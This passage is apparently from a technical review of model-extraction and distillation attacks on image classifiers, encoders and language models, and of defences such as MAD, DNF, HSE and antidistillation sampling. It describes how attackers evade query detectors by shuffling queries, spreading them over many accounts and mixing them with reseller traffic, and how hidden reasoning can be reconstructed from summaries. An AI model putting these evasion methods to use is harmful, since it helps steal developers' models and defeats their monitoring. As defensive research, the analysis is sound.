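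MAD doesn't depend on unfamiliar queries. Clones trained on soft labels were least accurate against MAD on clothing and CIFAR-10, though InI beat it on digits. MAD's advantage disappears if the attacker keeps only the top class, because this version of MAD rarely changes which class ranks first. On all three tasks, the better of the soft-label and hard-label clones against MAD is within 1.4 points of the undefended hard-label clone, so a company could again have got about the same protection with less computation by returning hard labels.

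The digit attacker got a better clone when the victim used Adaptive Misinformation or EDM than when it had no defence. Both defences retrain the victim, and the retrained model's probabilities may happen to be better for training a clone. The difference could also be noise, since Guo and colleagues report no standard deviations. In its original tests, EDM lowered the accuracy of the JBDA digit clone by nine points.

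#### Why did DNF do better than the other defences of its kind?

DNF also trains on unfamiliar images, yet it did at least as well as MAD against JBDA. Nobody has compared it directly with Adaptive Misinformation, EDM and InI, so the two sets of results don't strictly conflict, but the difference could have several causes.

The two papers' attacks were not equally strong. Without a defence, the CIFAR-10 clone reached 56.63% accuracy in one paper and 26.19% in the other. The lower figure is only 16 points above guessing, so a defence could reduce it only slightly. Luan and colleagues don't report how many seeds or rounds they used.

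DNF also changes the answers to familiar pictures. In the earlier exit counts, fewer than 2% of familiar pictures passed through the whole network, so nearly all got their probabilities from one of the small added classifiers. A JBDA query can therefore look familiar and still get different probabilities from those the original model would give. I'd expect this to hurt soft-label clones more than hard-label ones, and the soft-label clones did lose more (16.0 points against 5.7).

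The remaining 5.7 points can only be explained by the defended model returning wrong top classes. These may come from the later rounds of JBDA, when most queries are several steps away from a real picture and may resemble DNF's unfamiliar training images. Counting the wrong answers in each round would test this. It would also help to know the defended VGG model's accuracy, which Luan and colleagues don't give.

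#### Are JBDA's queries in-distribution at all?

Kariyappa and Qureshi count JBDA as an out-of-distribution attack because the victim model gives its queries low top probabilities. They tested Adaptive Misinformation against it with the same 150 seeds and six rounds that Guo and colleagues later used, and plotted the victim's accuracy against the clone's. Against clones trained on soft labels, Adaptive Misinformation had a better curve than MAD. For part of the curve, however, the attacker did better with hard labels, and there the two defences were about equal, with Adaptive Misinformation at best slightly ahead.

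Much of the disagreement between Kariyappa and Qureshi and Guo and colleagues probably comes from how much accuracy they let the defence lose. Guo and colleagues held Adaptive Misinformation to a loss of less than half a point, which forces a low threshold, so many JBDA queries get true answers. Kariyappa and Qureshi's curves extend to much larger losses. The two papers also tested different versions of MAD. The version Kariyappa and Qureshi tested changed top classes freely at its stronger settings.

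Attacks called JBDA don't always start from in-distribution seeds either. In the experiments of *QUEEN* (2024), a paper on another defence, a variant called JBDA-TR takes its seeds from the attacker's auxiliary dataset. A good result against that variant is therefore no evidence about an attacker with in-distribution seeds.

### An attacker with a large collection

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* considers a rival who knows what the service does and collects many unlabelled pictures of the kind it handles. The paper argues that this rival is realistic, because public research datasets, search engines and data vendors offer material from almost any domain. It concludes that the attack would be very effective and "virtually undetectable".

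This claim rests on argument rather than experiment. The nearest evidence in the paper is that its detector failed on the classifier of 256 everyday objects, where the attacker's pictures overlapped with the victim's. The paper also tested the opposite case, in which the attacker's collection was badly chosen. When the attacker sent photographs of retinas to the other four victims, the clones reached only 3.9% to 41.9%.

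Experiments described earlier support the claim that extraction works better when the attacker holds the same kind of data as the victim. In the *Caliber* tests, where the attacker held in-distribution pictures, clones of an undefended CIFAR-100 model reached about 0.94 of the victim's accuracy. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-100 clone, which used CIFAR-10 pictures as queries, reached 0.66.

Since the company can no longer identify the rival from the pictures, it would have to rely on prices and account rules. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* considers charging customers in advance for more than 100,000 queries. This would make it expensive to spread an attack over many accounts, but it would also exclude honest customers who can't pay. The paper predicts that identity checks and rate limits would slow the attack but not prevent it, and recommends more research on watermarks and similar ways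 to prove theft.

### Why a defence can't do much here

There is a simple reason to expect this pessimistic conclusion to hold for any defence that looks only at the pictures. As before, $v(x)$ and $d(x)$ are the top classes from the undefended and the defended victim, honest pictures come from $P$, and the rival's come from $Q$. Then

$$\Pr_{x\sim Q}[d(x)\neq v(x)] \;\le\; \Pr_{x\sim P}[d(x)\neq v(x)] + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

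$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same set of pictures. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no pictures in common.

If the rival's pictures follow the same distribution as honest customers' pictures, the distance is 0 and a defence changes the same share of answers for both. A defence that changes 1% of honest customers' top answers then changes about 1% of the rival's labels, or 230 of 23,000. The undefended bird classifier in Luan and colleagues' test got 18.8% of test birds wrong, so about 4,300 of the rival's labels would be wrong anyway, and another 230 would hardly matter.

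For teapots, the distance is close to 1 and the defence can change nearly every answer. If a quarter of the rival's pictures are teapots and the rest are ordinary bird photographs, the defence can change at most about 26% of the answers. JBDA doesn't test the limiting case, because its altered copies may also be far from $P$ by this measure. Even if they look like the originals, a good enough detector could recognise the computed changes.

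Could the company choose its 1% of wrong answers so cleverly that they do much more damage? It would have to make its answers hard to learn, because

$$\mathrm{Acc}_P(C) \;\ge\; \mathrm{Acc}_P(D) - \Pr_{x\sim P}[c(x)\neq d(x)]$$

where $c(x)$ is the clone's top class. This is the earlier MISLEADER calculation in general form. With more queries, a flexible clone should fail less and less often.

If the company consistently swaps two species in some kinds of photograph, the clone learns the swap and loses about as much accuracy as the service. If the company instead picks wrong answers at random, the clone loses less accuracy than the service, as it did with random noise in the *Caliber* tests.

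The limit also applies to MISLEADER, the defence by Cheng and colleagues. It doesn't apply to information that isn't in the picture itself, such as how many queries an account sends or who pays for them.

### What can the company still hide in the probabilities?

The first inequality doesn't restrict changes that keep the top class the same. But as with ADS-C, the most the company can gain from such changes is the difference between clones trained on soft labels and clones trained on hard labels.

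This difference seems to be small when the attacker has data like the victim's. It was 24 points for undefended bird classifiers queried with pictures of everyday objects, but in the JBDA tests above it was only 7 points for Luan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 victim and at most 3.3 for Guo and colleagues' victims. The *Caliber* tests found no difference. This makes sense because the clone learns very little from the top species for a picture of a teapot without the other probabilities, while the top species for a picture of a sparrow is usually the correct answer. Probabilities may still matter to an attacker with very few pictures, who has to learn more from each one.

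#### What the Model Privacy framework adds

*Model Privacy*, the 2025 framework by Wang and colleagues, studies this situation more abstractly. The service returns a number, $f^*(x)$, and the defence adds a change $e$ to it. The framework averages utility loss over the queries themselves, so the defence loses utility even if it makes large changes only to the answers for suspicious queries.

Its starting point is that exact answers are far more useful to an attacker than ordinary data. If $f^*$ is a straight line, two exact answers determine it, whereas an attacker who collects noisy observations from the world needs more and more of them to get closer to the line. The ratio of observations to exact answers needed grows without limit as the required error shrinks, and Wang and colleagues call an attack with this advantage *potent*. A *potent defence* reverses this and makes the defence strength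 defined earlier infinite.

The analysis covers attackers who use nearest neighbours, polynomial regression, kernel regression or neural networks. It includes defences with theoretical guarantees against all of these methods except nearest neighbours. Its main conclusion is that an effective change must depend on the queries and suit the attacker's learning method.

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line or polynomial, shows why. Suppose the attacker fits a model with $p$ parameters to $n$ answers, and the true function is one that the model can represent. If the vector $e$ contains the changes to all the answers, the fitted values differ from the true ones by $He$, where $H$ is a projection. A projection never makes a vector longer, so

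$$\frac{1}{n}\|He\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{1}{n}\|e\|^2$$

The right side is the utility loss, measured in squared error. For independent noise, the left side is on average only $p/n$ of the right side. With 3 parameters and 300 queries, the clone inherits on average 1% of the squared error added to honest customers' answers. With a constant change, as in the earlier nearest-neighbour example, it inherits all of that error, provided the model includes a constant term.

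A well-chosen structure can therefore make a defence a hundred times as effective as noise in this example, but it can't make the clone worse than the service itself on the pictures queried, which agrees with the argument about labels. The example also shows that "potent" is a weaker property than it sounds. A defence that puts a constant error in every answer counts as potent because no number of queries brings the clone arbitrarily close to $f^*$, even though the clone ends up exactly as good as the service the company sells.

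When the rival queries the model on inputs from one region and sells predictions in another, the inequality no longer limits the rival's error. For example, if a line is fitted to points between 0 and 1, a small error in its slope becomes a large error at 100. Defences against surrogate data exploit the same difference between the inputs the rival queries and the inputs on which the copy will be used.

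### Can an attacker generate realistic queries?

An attacker without suitable pictures might generate some. Zhao and colleagues warn that defences which give misleading answers to unfamiliar queries may struggle when generated queries closely mimic legitimate ones. *DiMEx*, a preprint from January 2026, tries to generate such queries with Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. The attack is data-free in that the attacker holds no pictures, but the generator was trained on an enormous number of real ones.

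Stable Diffusion turns a block of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, called a latent, into a picture. DiMEx searches for useful latents as follows:

1. It picks a point in a much smaller space and maps it to a latent with a fixed random matrix.
2. It creates a cloud of slightly different latents around this one, turns them into pictures and sends them to the victim.
3. It measures the entropy of the victim's answer and updates a statistical model of where the entropy is high.
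4. It uses that model to pick the next point, and at the end trains the clone on all the stored answers.

High entropy means the victim's prediction is uncertain, so the search should find pictures near the boundaries between classes. A hard label always has zero entropy, and the paper doesn't explain what guides the search when the victim returns only hard labels.

The table compares DiMEx with KnockoffNets and with DFME, a data-free attack that trains its generator from scratch. The figures are fidelity percentages for hard-label clones.

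| Victim | Queries | KnockoffNets | DFME | DiMEx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 | 35.4 | 25.1 | 41.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 55.2 | 62.3 | 68.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 100,000 | 79.2 | 85.2 | 83.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,000 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 35.0 | 18.0 | 45.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100,000 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 59.4 |

DiMEx's advantage is greatest early on, because its images have recognisable content from the first query, while DFME's generator still produces noise. By 100,000 queries, DFME had overtaken it on CIFAR-10. The DFME figures look surprisingly good, since Luan and colleagues allowed 20 million queries for the same attack on CIFAR-10, so the comparison needs to be repeated independently.

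#### Does DiMEx get past the detectors?

The experiments in *DiMEx* don't support its broad claim that the attack makes traditional out-of-distribution defences obsolete. They test two existing defences on CIFAR-10. PRADA lowered the attack's success rate from 84.9% to 61.2%, and a filter based on nearest neighbours lowered it to 68.2%. PRADA hardly detects KnockoffNets either, so evading it is little evidence that the attack would evade detectors that compare queries with the victim's data.

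A realistic picture can still be unfamiliar to the victim. Several detectors easily catch the real photographs that KnockoffNets sends. DiMEx also searches for pictures that make the victim unsure, and Adaptive Misinformation gives wrong answers to those pictures. HODA, which flags accounts that send too many hard pictures, might catch them too, but *DiMEx* doesn't test its attack against either defence.

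Its own countermeasure, the Hybrid Stateful Ensemble (HSE), combines the vote among smaller models described earlier with a check on the order of an account's queries. If $h_t$ is the victim's internal feature vector for query $t$, HSE computes the steps $u_t = h_t - h_{t-1}$ and averages the cosine between consecutive steps over a sliding window. The check assumes that an attacker's search moves steadily in some direction, while the steps between an honest customer's pictures change direction irregularly.

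The vote alone lowered DiMEx's success rate from 84.9% to 55.4%, the order check alone lowered it to 41.2%, and both together lowered it to 21.6%. Honest customers lost 1.4 points of accuracy, and the response time rose from 12.4 to 14.2 milliseconds. The paper doesn't define the success rate. The undefended 84.9% differs from DiMEx's fidelity of 83.1% at 100,000 queries and matches the figure for BESA, another attack in the comparison.

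The reasoning behind the order check has a mistake. *DiMEx* expects an average cosine near 0 for honest customers, whose pictures it assumes to be independent. For independent pictures, though, the two steps share the middle picture with opposite signs:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[u_t\cdot u_{t+1}]}{\mathbb{E}\,\|u_t\|^2} = \frac{-\mathrm{Var}(h)}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(h)} = -\frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mathrm{Var}(h)$ is the total variance of the features. After a jump to an unusual picture, the next step usually leads back. This alone would make a steady search easier to spot. But DiMEx sends its queries in clouds, and the pictures within a cloud are independent variations on one latent, so their steps should also average about −1/2. The reported results suggest that the check detects something, but it may not be steady movement.

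The paper doesn't test an attacker who knows about HSE. Such an attacker could shuffle the pictures from several clouds, mix in unrelated ones or spread them over many accounts. A rival who already owns thousands of bird photographs can send them in random order, so there is no search for the order check to detect.

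## Do the findings carry over to large pre-trained models and language-model services?

Most of the evidence comes from fairly small image classifiers. A company that wants a bird classifier today would probably download a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on millions of pictures, and adapt it to birds. The rival can download the same network, so it needs fewer answers from the company's model, and it becomes harder to tell which queries are unfamiliar. Both problems are worse for language models, because they return whole texts and receive prompts on almost any subject.

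### Starting from a strong public model

The clone's starting point can matter more than the company's defences. *Thief, Beware of What Get You There* (2021) describes an attack on a classifier that recognised 256 kinds of object with 78.4% accuracy. The attacker had 10,000 soft labels for pictures from the classifier's dataset. A ResNet-34 clone that started from ImageNet weights reached 78.1% accuracy, while one that started without them reached 20.1%.

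A pre-trained clone needs fewer answers because it has less left to learn. Companies often adapt a foundation model by *linear probing*, which means freezing the network and training only its last layer. Suppose the company and the rival both do this with the same public network, which turns a picture $x$ into $d$ features $h(x)$. The last layer has weights $w_k$ and a constant $b_k$ for each class, and the victim's probabilities satisfy

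$$\log\frac{y_k}{y_1} = (w_k - w_1)\cdot h(x) + (b_k - b_1)$$

The rival can compute $h(x)$ and receives the probabilities, so for each class, every query gives one linear equation in $d+1$ unknowns. With 1,024 features, 1,025 sufficiently varied pictures determine the last layer's behaviour exactly, whether there are 10 species or 200.

All 1,025 pictures could show teapots. Teapots are outside the bird task, but the public network has already learned to describe them with the same features that describe birds. A defence that gives wrong answers for teapots would still put errors in the equations. Returning only hard labels, rounding the outputs or retraining the deeper layers would also prevent an exact solution, but the rival may need only a good approximation.

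### Are classifiers built on foundation models easier to steal?

In *Examining the Threat Landscape*, Raj and Varma (2025) conclude that they are. They compared four ResNets, pre-trained on 1.2 million ImageNet images, with three vision transformers (ViTs), pre-trained on 14 million. They adapted each network to three tasks and attacked it with 5,000 random ImageNet images, for which the victim returned only hard labels. In the main experiment, the clone was a linear-probed ViT-L/16, the largest of the transformers. The table shows the smallest and largest linear-probed victims. The last column is calculated from their figures, and the three before it are percentages.

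| Task | Victim network | Victim accuracy | Clone accuracy | Fidelity | Normalised clone accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 80.74 | 82.97 | 73.20 | 1.03 |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/16 | 97.61 | 94.53 | 94.28 | 0.97 |
| 67 indoor scenes | ResNet-18 | 54.70 | 36.87 | 40.22 | 0.67 |
| 67 indoor scenes | ViT-L/16 | 87.39 | 59.03 | 60.52 | 0.68 |
| 256 kinds of object | ResNet-18 | 67.75 | 47.42 | 46.23 | 0.70 |
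| 256 kinds of object | ViT-L/16 | 94.13 | 62.83 | 62.94 | 0.67 |

Fidelity is 17 to 21 points higher for the transformer victims, but normalised clone accuracy is nearly the same for both kinds of victim. *DiMEx* cites the study as showing that transformer victims are significantly easier to steal. However, much of the difference in fidelity may reflect the victims' accuracy, because two accurate models must agree on most pictures. On CIFAR-10, the accuracies in the table imply a fidelity of at least 92% for the transformer and at least 64% for the ResNet.

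The result also depends on how the company adapts its network. When Raj and Varma retrained every layer of the victim, fidelity on CIFAR-10 was between 91% and 94% for all six networks they tested. Three of the four ResNets were easier to copy than the ViT-B/16. On the dataset with 256 kinds of object, two of the ResNets were again easier to copy than the ViT-B/16. The transformers remained easier to copy only on indoor scenes.

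The study better supports a different claim, that foundation models help the attacker. Against a ResNet-18 victim on CIFAR-10, a clone built on CLIP, a network pre-trained on pictures and text, reached 77.12% fidelity, while a ResNet-34 clone reached 64.53%. Against a ViT-B/16 victim on indoor scenes, a ViT-L/16 clone reached 46.79% and the ResNet-34 clone 25.44%. The ResNet-34 clone did about as well as the other clones only against some of the smaller victims.

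In the fully retrained CIFAR-10 test, 5,000 hard labels gave a fidelity above 90%, compared with 77% from 30,000 randomly chosen hard labels in Pal and colleagues' earlier experiments. The comparison is rough because the networks and training differed. An attack that needs fewer queries is harder to detect. If a detector cut off each account after 100 queries, the attacker would need only 50 accounts rather than the 500 calculated earlier.

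Some of the clone's accuracy comes from pre-training rather than from the victim. Raj and Varma found that the large transformers already separate the ten CIFAR-10 classes fairly well before any training on CIFAR-10. An attacker could therefore label a few hundred pictures by hand and train a decent classifier without querying the victim. The study doesn't include this baseline.

There is little evidence on how defences perform in this setting, apart from the Swin Transformer test described earlier. In that test, DNF still worked but had a much smaller effect than on bird images.

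### Services that return features

Some companies sell access to an *encoder*, a model that turns each picture a customer sends into a list of numbers (a *feature vector*). The customer uses these vectors to train a small classifier for their own task. A rival can train a clone to return the same vectors. Researchers usually judge the clone by the accuracy of classifiers trained on its vectors.

The company can't fall back on hard labels here, because a feature vector has no top class and customers need the numbers. Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *BESA*, describe three ways to alter the vectors. With an invented vector (0.82, −0.07, 0.31, −0.64), they work as follows:

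- The service keeps only the largest entries, ignoring signs. Keeping two gives (0.82, 0, 0, −0.64).
- The service rounds every entry. Rounding to one decimal gives (0.8, −0.1, 0.3, −0.6).
- The service adds a calculated change that should mislead the clone's training, much as MAD does with probabilities.

Ren and colleagues cite an experiment in which such defences lowered the accuracy of classifiers built on the clone from 78.12% to 42.07%. Their own attack, BESA, recovers some of the lost accuracy. The attacker applies known defences to their own encoders, uses the results to identify the company's defence, and then estimates the original vectors. In the best case, this improved the accuracy of existing attacks by 24.63%, which is consistent with the earlier results on reconstructing class probabilities. In BESA's main setting, the company's defence is among those the attacker has prepared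 for, but Ren and colleagues report that the attack also works against others.

A detector by Dubiński and colleagues measures how much of the encoder's output space a customer's queries cover. A customer such as a birdwatching company should get vectors from a small region, while a rival who wants to copy the whole encoder has to cover much more. The detector wouldn't help against a rival who wants only the part that is useful for birds.

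### Why copying a language model is data-based extraction

To copy a language model, an attacker starts with a collection of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks. The attacker sends them to the victim model, stores the replies and trains a clone to produce the same text. Developers call this distillation, and Lawfare treats "distillation attack" and "model extraction attack" as synonyms. The victim is usually called the teacher and the clone the student.

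The prompts are the attacker's data, so this is data-based extraction with text instead of pictures. If $y_{i,t}$ is the $t$-th token (a word or part of a word) in the reply to prompt $x_i$, the clone's training minimises

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t} \log C\big(y_{i,t} \mid x_i,\, y_{i,1},\dots,y_{i,t-1}\big)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss for hard labels, with one label per token. A reply of 1,000 tokens gives the attacker 1,000 labels for one query. *Reasoning models* write out intermediate steps before answering. These steps, called the *reasoning trace*, are especially valuable because the attacker can train the clone on how to reach the answer as well as on the answer itself.

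Attackers could copy language models before today's chatbots existed. Raj and Varma cite a 2020 paper in which Krishna and colleagues copied models fine-tuned from BERT, an early pre-trained language model, by sending queries that made no sense for the task. An attacker on a modern service has little reason to send such queries, because sensible prompts are easy to find.

Sensible prompts also look like ordinary traffic. A rival and a pupil might send the same school mathematics problem, so a defence that looks at one prompt at a time can't give a bad answer to the rival alone. An attacker of a general language service is therefore more like one who holds in-distribution data than one who holds only out-of-distribution data.

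### Antidistillation sampling

In *Antidistillation Sampling*, Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) try to poison the reasoning trace as the victim model generates it. A language model computes a probability for every next token, then draws one. The defence raises the probability of tokens that should harm a clone. Like MAD, it relies on a stand-in, here a smaller language model with parameters $\theta$.

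The company first computes the gradient $g$ of the stand-in's loss on tasks it wants to protect, then makes a slightly worse copy by moving the parameters a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g$. For each token $k$, the defence compares the two:

$$\Delta_k = \frac{\log p_{\theta+\epsilon g}(k) - \log p_{\theta}(k)}{\epsilon}, \qquad p'(k) \propto p(k)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda \Delta_k}$$

Here $p$ is the victim's own distribution, $\tau$ is the temperature and $\lambda$ sets the strength. A token gets a high score if the worse copy gives it a higher probability than the original does. For small steps, this is equivalent to measuring how much the stand-in's loss would rise if it trained on that token. ADS-C, described earlier, uses the same kind of formula for class probabilities.

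Suppose three tokens have probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the temperature is 1, and $\lambda\Delta$ is (−0.5, 0, 1). The new probabilities are about (0.47, 0.22, 0.30), so the victim now samples the third token, originally the least likely, about three times as often. The calculation needs two extra passes through the stand-in per token, but no new gradient.

In the experiments, the attacker held school mathematics questions from GSM8K and competition problems from MATH. The victim had 7 billion parameters, and the stand-in and the clone were different models with 3 billion each. At one setting, the victim still answered about 70% of questions correctly, while the clone did worse than it had before training on the victim's replies. Raising the temperature, a simpler way to spoil the text, had the same effect on the clone only once the victim's accuracy had fallen to 20%.

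These accuracies understate how much honest customers lose. In one of Savani and colleagues' examples at about 71% accuracy, the trace consists of unrelated words such as "fiber" and a claim that the model can't help with sales calculations, followed by a correct solution. This counts as a success if only the final answer is checked, but a customer who pays to read the reasoning would probably not consider it one.

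Later papers agree that readability is a problem. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) reports traces that switch language in the middle of an English problem, and argues that evaluations must measure fluency as well as accuracy. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes incoherent grammar, nonsense tokens and loops. It also criticises another defence, DOGe (Defensive Output Generation), whose traces abruptly change topic or repeat themselves in different words. Both papers propose defences that produce cleaner text, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* reports that its poisoned traces still produce worse clones than ordinary traces do.

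#### Rewriting the trace afterwards

A company could also let the victim reason normally and rewrite the trace before returning it. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) tested this on mathematics and general-knowledge questions. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of clones trained on the rewritten traces fell to about 10%, roughly the level of guessing. The victim's accuracy rose by as much as 34.7%, whereas antidistillation sampling and DOGe both lowered it.

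Such a large improvement suggests the rewriting also corrects the reasoning, so it may not carry over to a victim that is already strong. The clone's result also helps the company less than it appears to, because an attacker who notices the clone is guessing can go back to the public model the clone started from.

### Does the damage survive further training?

Most tests of these defences end once the clone has been trained on the victim's text, a step called *distillation*. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that a capable attacker would go on to use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers and training makes the successful attempts more likely. In nearly all their tests, reinforcement learning alone produced a better model than distillation alone, and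 distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best.

One test of antidistillation sampling used a clone with 0.5 billion parameters and a victim with 1.5 billion on mathematics problems. The three settings tested lowered the victim's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% in relative terms. Immediately after distillation, the clones trained on poisoned traces were worse than the clone trained on normal ones. After reinforcement learning, the gap almost vanished at the two milder settings, and these clones were still better than a model trained by reinforcement learning without the victim's help. The damage lasted at the strongest setting, but that setting also made the victim nearly useless.

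Distillation gives the clone new ways to solve problems, even if it uses them unreliably, and reinforcement learning then trains it to use them more reliably. Suppose a defence halves the clone's chance of solving a certain problem from 10% to 5%. If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts falls only from 99.9% to 96%, so the clone almost always has a correct solution to learn from.

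The same paper examines a defence that the companies behind Claude, GPT and Gemini already use, which is to return a summary of the reasoning and hide the full trace. Like returning only hard labels, this removes information instead of distorting it. Javaheri and colleagues found that the summaries and final answers still contain enough information to reconstruct reasoning that is useful for training. After reinforcement learning, clones trained on these reconstructions did about as well as clones trained on full traces. The team made this comparison for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and an open model, but had no full traces for Gemini Flash 3.6. They disclosed the results to the three companies before publication.

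The clones trained with reinforcement learning all had at most 3 billion parameters, and every task was mathematics. Larger models may behave differently, and reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks without checkable answers, such as writing style. The results still cast serious doubt on any defence whose only evidence is the clone's accuracy right after distillation.

Javaheri and colleagues expect more from defences that examine many related queries together, and from refusing queries on whole subjects where the risk justifies it. They cite a case from Anthropic's reports in which safeguards against cybersecurity queries reportedly stopped a rival from using Claude Fable 5 to improve its own model's cyber skills. Such refusals also affect honest security researchers.

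### What do the developers report?

The most detailed public description of an attack is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026). It attributes over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. That is an average of about 700 exchanges for each of the roughly 24,000 accounts mentioned earlier, which a busy honest customer could easily reach.

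The reported tactics match those that defeat detectors for image classifiers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the attackers' prompts with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic says that individual prompts often looked harmless, but that the campaigns stood out for their repetition, narrow subjects, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Some prompts asked Claude to grade other answers, which gives the attacker a reward signal for reinforcement learning, and poisoned reasoning traces would do little against that.

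Anthropic lists four responses:

- It runs classifiers that look for distillation patterns, including attempts to extract reasoning, and tools that look for coordinated accounts.
- It shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities.
- It has tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.
- It is developing safeguards that make Claude's output less useful for distillation without harming legitimate customers.

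All of this is self-reported. The statement gives no false-alarm rate, no miss rate and no measurement of how much worse a clone becomes. Anthropic also uses the attacks to argue for export controls, a policy it already supported. Detection did not immediately end the largest campaign, which was MiniMax's. Anthropic says it detected the campaign while it was under way, but when a new Claude model appeared, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Javaheri and colleagues think that current defences of this kind probably detect attacks only in hindsight.

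Other developers have made similar claims in less detail. According to Lawfare, OpenAI and Google reported distillation attacks in February, and Google mentioned one that used 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a September report on activity since December 2025, lists distillation as one of seven kinds of misuse. According to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), Anthropic reported disrupting attacks from seven China-based laboratories and linked the operators behind the largest attacks to Alibaba.

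MeriTalk reports that three US government agencies also alleged in September that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. Javaheri and colleagues note that earlier allegations against DeepSeek drew a rebuttal and later resurfaced.

Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how good the clones are. In April, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further. Answering that would require comparing a model trained with the victim's answers to the same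 model trained without them, as Javaheri and colleagues did on a small scale.
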